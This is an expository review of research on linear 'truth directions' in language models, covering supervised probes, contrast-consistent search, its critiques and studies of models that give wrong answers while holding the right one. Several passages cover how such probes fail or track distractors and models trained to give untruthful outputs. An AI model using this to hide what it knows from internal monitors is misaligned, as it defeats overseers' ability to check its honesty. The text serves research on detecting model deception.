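A probe with thousands of adjustable weights might create a separation that the model does not have. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe, trained on statements about animals, then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With the model's original weights, all four reached 1.0, so the separation comes from the model's training.

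The separation does not appear in every model to the same degree. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a lenient threshold, yet the probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama 3.1 8B, five in the 70B version, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B version. This evidence suggests that the difficulty with negation that Levinstein and Herrmann found was due at least partly to the models they tested.

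Probes trained on simple statements also had some success with a model's own answers. Bao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of a set of trivia questions 20 times, and 55% of the answers were right. Among the answers that a probe classified as true, 64% were right. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. Gemma did about as well as the probe when Kumaran and colleagues asked it to check its own answers.

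Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried to find a universal truth direction by training on more varied data. The hyperplane is a linear probe's flat boundary between true and false, perpendicular to the truth direction. The researchers first trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but 54% accurate on eight other datasets.

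They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on three kinds left out of training: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Accuracy on the new tasks rose to about 70% in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 65% when they asked the model whether each answer was correct. The variety of the training data mattered much more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

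Liu and colleagues take this as support for a universal direction, though the results leave room for doubt. A probe with 70% accuracy still misjudges three answers in ten, and in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model the best probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than simply asking the model. The researchers also chose most of the wrong answers at random or had another model write them, so the test is weak evidence about the mistakes a model makes itself.

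### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels must label every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third label, "neither", for statements containing invented names that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

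The method trains three probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and combines their scores into three probabilities. It reads the hidden states of every token because the word that determines whether a statement is true may not be the last one. Ordinary two-way probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even though the researchers had added an option to abstain. The three-way probe separated the classes better and transferred better to new topics.

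The results are evidence against a single scale running from false to true. A measure of how many independent directions the "true" and "false" directions amount to averaged 1.93, whereas it would be 1 if the two pointed exactly opposite ways, as they would on a single scale. Moving hidden states along the "true" direction also changed the probability of the correct word, relative to a random alternative, nearly three times as much as moving them along the difference-of-means direction did.

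The third label is relevant to whether a model can recognise that it does not know something. If a two-way probe gives an invented city a middling score, it could be detecting the model's ignorance or simply working badly, and we cannot tell which from the score. However, "Staakess" may differ from a real but obscure city in ways unrelated to knowledge, such as its unfamiliar spelling. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that further checks are needed on whether their invented statements can stand in for facts that a model has not learned.

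### Where the directions diverge

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to a universal truth direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths, then trained a probe on each dataset to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Because the errors were the model's own, this is a closer test of hallucination than one using supplied statements.

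Probes transferred between similar sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed elsewhere. The researchers compared the directions the probes learned using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was above 0.7 between two of the general-knowledge sets and below 0.5 for most other pairs. When they trained probes that could use only a few of the numbers in a hidden state, most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of those numbers.

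"Orthogonal" somewhat overstates this. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Directions with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would therefore still share far more than chance. But this overlap was not enough to be useful. A probe trained on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on that task, and no weighted combination of the other six directions closed the gap.

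Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that such failures do not rule out a general truth direction. A probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of the general direction and a specialised one, and so transfer badly. They trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting when the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the data performed well on everything, including those cases.

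Ying and colleagues also criticise plain cosine similarity. The hidden states they studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, so most of the comparison is noise. A version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to the dimensions in which the data vary explained 98% of the differences in how well probes transferred, while the plain version explained 56%.

The success of joint training is weaker evidence for a shared notion of truth than it looks, because one direction can work on every task by containing a separate piece for each. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and Azizian and colleagues found that adding together seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. Testing a probe on a task absent from its training is fairer. On such tasks, Liu and colleagues reached 70% accuracy, while Azizian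 and colleagues saw large drops in performance.

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers probing different layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false statements of that kind almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated versions was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. From the middle layers on, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement. Around layer 12, a direction that flips with negation and one that does not were about equally strong. Bao and colleagues read this model's hidden states at about that depth, so their choice of layer may partly explain their two failures with negation.

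The direction that a probe finds also depends partly on how hard the statements are to check and what the model has been asked to do. Poulis and colleagues made statements harder to check without requiring new knowledge, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". For these statements, and for sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", a truth direction emerged only in later layers. Transfer from simple statements fell sharply when checking took a few steps. Telling the model to assess whether each statement was correct also changed the direction and could improve transfer to simple factual statements.

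The evidence still shows a strong separation of true from false in simple factual statements, especially in more capable models, but much weaker transfer to other tasks. Azizian and colleagues tested their probes on tasks absent from training. The probes classified 34% of the wrong answers as correct on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of tests. A stricter method of setting the cut-off lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then classified only 24% of the right answers as correct.

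## Searching for a truth direction without labels

Azizian and colleagues trained their probes on answers labeled right or wrong. Such labels come from people, so a probe trained on them learns what people believe, which may differ from what the model has computed. If the labelers share a misconception that the model lacks, the probe will learn to classify the misconception as true. Labels are also unavailable for questions that nobody can answer yet.

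Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels. "Yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question, so a direction that represents truth should give the two answers opposite values, and the method searches for a direction that does. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to have this property. If they were right, the method would provide better evidence of knowledge than a supervised probe does, because it would have found the difference between true and false without being trained on labeled examples.

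### How the method works

The researchers write out each yes-or-no question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each of these contrast pairs is true, but the training procedure uses no labels showing which. They run both texts through the model and record the hidden state at the last token.

The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is that one comes from a text ending in "Yes" and the other from a text ending in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "yes" state from each "yes" state and the average "no" state from each "no" state, a step called normalisation.

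They then train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. Call its two outputs for a question *p*(yes) and *p*(no). Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to one. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to zero.

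| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method needs both the consistency loss and the confidence loss, because a probe could minimize the first alone by giving every text a probability of 0.5, and the second alone by giving every text 0.

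To answer a question, the trained probe averages *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no). Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.85, which counts as "yes" because it is above 0.5. The probe may swap true and false, because its training doesn't determine which is which. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so their evaluation relied partly on labels and no probe could score below 50% on a test set. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. Whichever group the probe puts that claim in is the false one.

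### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of texts, reading comprehension, story endings and common sense. They compared the method with asking the model directly, which meant checking which of the two answers it assigned a higher probability. They also trained a supervised probe on labeled examples to estimate how much information the hidden states held. The table gives the average accuracy for five of the models. The researchers left the sixth, T0, out of their averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

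| Model | Asking directly | Contrast-consistent search | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Contrast-consistent search was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly, and nearly two-thirds of that gain came from T5. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. The figures for asking directly include a correction that moved the cut-off between the two answers until the model gave each one half the time. This correction raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, slightly more than contrast-consistent search then added.

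A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others. Training on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across datasets, so the method was not just picking up quirks of individual datasets. But it did poorly on RoBERTa and on GPT-J, the only one of the six models built like today's chatbots. The supervised probe reached 78% on GPT-J, so the hidden states held information that the label-free method missed.

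### The misleading-prompt test

One experiment bears on whether a model can represent one thing and say another. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, one of which was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected models to imitate the pattern and answer wrongly, even if they "knew" better. Only UnifiedQA lost much accuracy, falling from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

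Burns and colleagues found that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA may have been confused by the unusual opening rather than imitating falsehoods. This weakens the case that the model knows better than it says. After a movie review, it gave less probability to "positive" and "negative" and more to irrelevant tokens, many of them numbers. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence of imitation, since several of the absurd answers were numbers. But a model that responds to a movie review with a number is not asserting something it takes to be false.

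The result also depended on which hidden states the probe read. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The probe had been reading the encoder's hidden states. When it read the decoder's instead, the prefix lowered the probe's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. So the encoder kept information about the right answer that was partly lost in the decoder. This is evidence that a model's hidden states can contain information that its answers don't reveal, but not that the model chose an answer it had judged to be wrong.

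### Why other features fit equally well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research disputed the assumption that few features besides truth have the required consistency. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), they proved that any feature that divides the questions into two groups can satisfy the conditions perfectly.

The proof works with any rule that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether the number of words is even. For each question with an even number of words, the probe outputs 1 for the "yes" text and 0 for the "no" text. For every other question, it outputs 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". The two outputs always add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, as good as a probe that tracked truth, even though its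 answers depend only on whether the number of words is even.

This is possible because the loss is computed separately for each pair. It requires the two outputs in a pair to be opposites, but it does not specify which text should get the higher output or connect the answers to different questions.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any set of questions, we can replace both of a probe's outputs for each question with one minus the output, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01. The confidence loss drops from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original formula measures only how close the outputs are to 0. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by also measuring how close they are to 1, which makes the confidence loss 0.01 in both cases. With the corrected formula, replacing outputs this way can turn any probe into one that gives any pattern of answers,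 without changing its loss.

As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. For example, a model may have no direction for whether a question has an even number of words. The method might still find truth in practice, but that would be because truth is prominent in the hidden states, which experiments would have to establish.

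### Inserted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and on two versions of T5. In one, they asked about the sentiment of movie reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They trained 50 probes on Chinchilla, each starting from different random weights. The probes mostly identified the sentiment when the prompts didn't include the extra word. When it was added, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, and many identified perfectly which word had been added.

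A probe that only detects "Banana" cannot do this, because both texts in a pair contain the word and would get the same output. The probe has to respond to a combination, for example by giving high values to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". The first theorem describes this kind of probe, and the one found here was linear.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Supervised probes worked well throughout these experiments, so the hidden states still contained the correct answer, but it was not their most prominent feature.

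Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, so the result does not show that the method had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In a further test, the prompt included no opinion on the text in question, but its examples showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, misclassifying any text about a company. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while staying fairly accurate on other topics.

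Probes of the version of T5 trained to follow instructions were harder to mislead. It took several repetitions of Alice's explicit opinion to mislead them, and the anti-capitalist examples did not mislead them at all. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the instruction training is responsible. If so, the method may work better on assistants than the results for Chinchilla, a base model, suggest.

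The wording of ordinary prompts also mattered. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's probes became more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction should not affect a method that detects what a model knows. However, the instruction may change what the model computes, as Poulis and colleagues found with supervised truth directions.

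### Contrast pairs do most of the work

Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that use the same contrast pairs but not the consistency loss. Both subtract the normalised "no" state from the normalised "yes" state for each question. The first takes the direction along which these differences vary most, and the second looks for a direction along which they form two clusters. The methods were 70.1% and 70.2% accurate, respectively, compared with 71.2% for contrast-consistent search.

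The pairs work because their two texts differ only in the answer. Subtracting one text's state from the other's cancels most of what they share, such as the topic. Normalisation has already removed the average effect of the word "yes" or "no". Much of what remains depends on whether the answer fits the question.

There is also a mathematical reason why the methods perform alike, which Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, credit to earlier researchers. Let *a* and *b* be the scores of the "yes" and "no" states along some direction, each with an average of zero after normalisation. The variance of their difference is

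Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*)

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when the two scores tend to have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Searching for the direction of greatest variance therefore favors much the same properties as contrast-consistent search.

Schouten and Bloem tested how much each part of the loss contributes, using Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which the full method worked well. Probes trained with only the confidence loss were between 81% and 100% accurate on average. Those trained with only the consistency loss, which is based on the logical relation between a statement and its negation, were between 60% and 70% accurate. The confidence loss favors directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, and in these datasets truth was one of them.

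### Is truth one of only a few candidates?

Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, had already accepted that a model could have several truth-like features. One might represent what is true and another what a human would say is true. Burns guessed that the models of the time had only the second. If so, avoiding labels would lose much of its purpose, because a model trained on human text could represent human beliefs in its hidden states anyway.

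The defense is that there should be few such features. A model rarely needs to represent whether Bill Gates would agree with a statement unless the prompt asks about him. Researchers could therefore list every direction that satisfies the consistency conditions and pick out the right one with a little extra information. Burns expects perhaps two to eight candidates, and thinks even a thousand would be manageable. For example, researchers could test the candidates on questions that no human can answer. A feature that represents human opinion should give each possible answer a probability near 50%, while one that represents the model's own view could give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

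Farquhar and colleagues expect the search to find many candidates, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and all of these sets of beliefs could be consistent. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) argues that people were too enthusiastic about the original results. Farquhar and colleagues report that Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy, which makes it hard to treat any one of them as showing what the model knows.

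Schouten and Bloem modified contrast-consistent search to produce a ranked list of directions instead of a single one. They applied it to COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, on which the original method usually did little better than chance. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, such as smiling at a man who cuts in line, or unpleasant, such as confronting him. The second direction identified the right answers with 70% accuracy. The truth direction was near the top of a short list, but the researchers needed labels to confirm which one it was.

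*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) also supports the defenders. The researchers trained models to give untruthful outputs in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers, fitted either with or without labels, generalised from truthful examples to untruthful ones. So a direction found without labels can still track the right answer when a model has been trained to give a wrong one.

### Tests on newer models

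The method can still do very well on simple statements. Schouten and Bloem's probes for Llama 2 7B were at least 99% accurate on statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish translations when they read activations at the answer token. Supervised probes also find a clear truth direction for these kinds of statements.

Detecting a model's own errors is harder. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting hallucinations in answers from four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On question answering, contrast-consistent search had an average AUROC between 0.54 and 0.62, depending on the model. A supervised classifier of the kind that Azaria and Mitchell introduced, trained on labeled examples from the same datasets, scored between 0.74 and 0.81. The lack of labels does not explain the whole gap, because perplexity, a measure of how unlikely an answer is under the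 model's output probabilities, also needs no labels and scored between 0.67 and 0.76. Contrast-consistent search did better on maths problems, scoring between 0.65 and 0.73.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested contrast-consistent search and related methods on Llama 3.1 models, under conditions closer to real use. One dataset contained claims by politicians and other public figures, which differed in accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, most of the methods picked up political leaning. This result is more troubling than that of the "Banana" experiment because nobody had inserted the distracting feature.

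Another test mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which have no objectively right answer. A good method should give the political statements middling scores, but many methods gave them scores at least as confident as those for the maths. Some had only learned to tell maths from politics. This also weakens Burns's proposal to identify the model's own view by its confidence on hard questions, which works only if confidence means that the answer is known.

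Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct or safe examples in the training data. The original experiments used balanced datasets, but a developer who wants to catch rare errors will have mostly error-free examples and cannot balance them without labels. On computer commands that were either safe or malicious, the label-free methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as length. They often did even worse when nearly all the examples were safe. Combining several probes or adding supervision from an easier task helped only sometimes.

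Researchers continue to build on contrast-consistent search. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, treats the probe's output as a "belief score". But the original method now has little support as a way to find out what a model knows. A later reviewer of Burns's post credits the work with showing that label-free methods can succeed at all, but concludes that in hindsight the original method does not look particularly promising. Canavan and colleagues also warn in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that its failures may go unnoticed. These methods are most useful when nobody has the right answers, but in those cases a developer would have no direct way to discover that a probe was tracking political leaning instead of truth.

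## Wrong answers from models that hold the right one

When researchers know the right answers, they can test for hidden knowledge more directly by checking whether a model holds the right answer to a question it got wrong. Some use probes to score several answers to the same question, and others reword the question and ask it again.

### Choosing among 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. They let the models answer freely, often in full sentences, and looked for the best token for a probe to read. Earlier researchers had mostly used the last token of the reply or the question, but Orgad and colleagues used a token from the exact answer, which another model located within each reply. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Mistral on three datasets. The scores in the first row are based on the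 lowest logit among the answer's tokens, without a probe.

| Score | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Pronouns (Winobias) | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe's advantage over the model's outputs was not always this large. For the base version of Llama 3 on trivia, the lowest token probability in the answer had an AUROC of 0.82, the same as the probe's. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat the logits unless the two tasks needed similar skills.

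The probe at the end of the question did fairly well before the model had given any answer, when it could only be detecting whether the model was likely to get the question right. To find out whether a probe can also tell right from wrong answers to the same question, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one that the probe scored highest. For example, they asked Mistral which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked "Blaenavon", which is correct.

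The next table shows how often four methods of choosing an answer were right on trivia questions, again for the instruction-tuned Mistral. The rows group the questions by the answers the model gave in its 30 attempts.

| Questions | Greedy decoding | Random pick | Most frequent answer | Probe's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Right at least half the time, but not always | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
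| Right and wrong about equally often | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, right at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison with a random pick exaggerates the probe's success in the last row, which looks like the best evidence that the model knew better than it said. A random pick from the 30 answers usually lands on the common wrong one. Even a meaningless score could do better, because it would ignore how often each answer came up. With only two different answers, as in the Wales example, it would choose the right one about half the time. The questions that Mistral got right and wrong about equally often are a fairer test. On those, the probe was right 78% of the time, well above what we would expect from a meaningless score.

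On questions that Mistral mostly got right, the probe was ten percentage points less accurate than simply taking the most frequent answer. With the base version of Mistral, the probe's overall accuracy was 62%, compared with 63% for greedy decoding. On the questions that this version mostly got wrong, the probe picked the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. The probe could not help when all 30 answers were wrong.

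### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues wanted a measure of knowledge that did not depend on which answers a model happened to give. They start with a set of correct and incorrect answers to one question and a score for each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

*K* = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

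Suppose a question has two correct answers, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three wrong ones, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The first correct answer outranks all three wrong ones and the second outranks only one, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and *K* is 0.67. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge perfect only when *K* is 1.

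The value of *K* depends on where the scores come from. An internal score can use the hidden states, while an external score can use only the output probabilities. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by a margin too large to be chance. Because *K* compares only answers to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions cannot inflate it.

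Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions per model. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and unambiguous. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and had another model judge each one against a reference answer. For 64% of the questions, the tested model had not produced the reference answer, so they added it to the candidates.

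The internal score came from a linear probe. The three external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). P(True) was the best external score for every model and topic, but the probe beat it every time. The probe's *K* was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. These are relative differences, so if the best external score ranked half of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% of them correctly.

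In 56% of all questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Most surprisingly, in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. The figure was still 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where no sampled answer was right and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. The probe is unlikely to have done this by luck, because the questions about marriages had more than 200 labeled answers each on average.

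Little of this knowledge was easy to use. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the samples whenever it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already having the reference answer.

Gemma had the widest gap but gained the least from the probe, one percentage point. It also had the lowest accuracy of the three models once the reference answers were included, at 27.6%. Its wide gap may therefore be due more to poor external scores than to an unusual amount of hidden knowledge.

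### A trained probe against untrained scores

The comparison favors the probe in one respect. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labeled answers to 2,000 questions, 500 on each of the test's four topics, but did not train the external scores. They computed P(True) from a single prompt without examples, although Kadavath and colleagues had found that examples improve it.

The probe could not have learned the answers in training, because the researchers removed any test questions from the training data. A linear probe cannot learn who a particular person married from examples of other couples, however many there are, so that information has to come from the model's hidden states. Each training question also came with one right and one wrong answer, so the probe could not succeed by learning which questions were hard. It did almost as well with half as many questions, which suggests that it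 was learning something fairly simple.

But the probe could have learned what right answers to such questions tend to look like. The right answers in its training data were greedy answers that matched the reference exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which often produces improbable text. A probe could partly separate the two by how clean and complete a name was, and the reference answers that the researchers added to the test were also clean and complete. This would not explain the whole result, because many wrong candidates are clean, complete names too, such as "BMW" in the Volvo case.

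A fairer test would train an external score on the same 2,000 questions. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. The choice of scores matters, because Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without P(True). Villuri and colleagues compared probes with better-matched scores from the outputs in yes-or-no tasks, and the probes' advantage in AUROC was only between 0.008 and 0.076. The experiments show that hidden states contain information about which answer is right, but it remains uncertain how much of that information is missing from the outputs, and the figure of 40% is probably too high.

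### Errors on well-known facts

A model's own answers can also show, without any probe, that it holds the right answer. Simhi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B trivia questions and real search queries from Natural Questions. Each model answered each question six times with a neutral prompt, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a fairly low temperature. The researchers counted a fact as well known if all six answers were right, and left out facts that the model got right only some of the time.

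They then asked about the well-known facts again in four settings:

- **Truthful:** the prompt told the model to give entirely factual and precise answers.
- **Persona:** a character asked for help with some very hard questions.
- **Alice-Bob:** a story full of typing errors described Bob, the weaker of two students, trying to scrape through a test.
- **Snowballing:** the prompt opened with three wrongly answered questions, such as one giving helium as the element with the symbol H.

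The middle columns of the table show how often the models now gave a wrong answer, as a share of the facts they knew well. The last column shows the share of these errors that disappeared when the researchers added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". The ranges cover the three models and, in the last column, both datasets.

| Setting | Errors, trivia | Errors, Natural Questions | Errors repaired |
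|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4–5% | 8–12% | 17–34% |
| Persona | 4–6% | 9–13% | 21–35% |
| Alice-Bob | 4–6% | 9–14% | 17–28% |
| Snowballing | 11–18% | 16–24% | 9–51% |

The same instruction corrected only 1% to 3% of the errors attributed to ignorance, and Simhi and colleagues suspect that they misclassified even those. The instruction contains no information about the questions, so it can help only when the model already holds the answer.

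Part of the difference follows from the definitions. Every error despite knowledge occurs on a question the model answers correctly under another prompt, so almost any change to the prompt has a good chance of correcting the error. In the truthful setting, the prompt already included an instruction to be factual and precise when the model made the errors, and adding a nearly identical instruction corrected up to a third of them. Other wordings worked just as well. The added instruction may therefore have helped by changing the prompt rather than by making the model try harder to tell the truth.

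Different models seem to make these errors mostly on different questions. Among facts that two models both knew well, the questions that either got wrong overlapped by only 10% to 36%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that know the right answer but give a wrong one with high certainty after small changes to a prompt. *HACK* (2025) reports that these high-certainty errors form a consistent subset, so they are not just noise. A developer who relied on low output probabilities to flag doubtful answers would miss them.

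If a model registered that these answers were false as it gave them, its hidden states might distinguish them from other answers. Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on hidden states to sort answers into correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. The classifiers were between 60% and 70% accurate in the snowballing setting and about 50% accurate in the others, compared with 33% for guessing. The hidden states therefore differ somewhat between the three groups, but not enough to show that the model recognises most of these errors as errors.

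### How often rewording finds the answer

The rates above are shares of well-known facts, so they do not show how many of a model's errors occur despite knowledge. Suppose a model knows 600 of 1,000 facts well, partly knows 100 and does not know the other 300. If it gets 5% of the well-known facts wrong, it makes 30 errors despite knowledge, compared with 300 from ignorance. The number of errors despite knowledge also depends heavily on how we count the partly known facts.

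Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count wrong answers of this kind generously. They took trivia and other factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again in up to 30 equivalent wordings, with several instructions and decoding settings. If any attempt produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion, after a psychology experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know it was Noah. A strong association between the wrong name and the rest of the question can hide the mistake. If every attempt produced a confident wrong answer, they called the error a confabulation. If the model never got the answer right but expressed doubt at least once, they classed the question as expressed uncertainty.

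The table shows how the wrong answers divided when the researchers used ten rewordings. For the second column, one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Share of initially wrong answers | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

This is only weak evidence that models hold the right answer in nearly two-thirds of the cases where they give a wrong one, because a single success was enough to count as knowledge. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right on about five of the 30 wordings (17%) and Llama on about four (13%). Simhi and colleagues would place most such questions in the range between knowledge and ignorance that they left out. Some of the successes may be lucky guesses, especially where a question has few plausible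 answers. Kim and colleagues assembled their dataset to study these categories, so the proportions may differ in ordinary use.

The rewordings do not seem to have revealed the answers. On average, they did not make the right answer more probable, and this also held for questions the models never got right. The labels mostly settled after about ten rewordings. Further rewordings could only change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, so 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors for which these models could not reach the answer.

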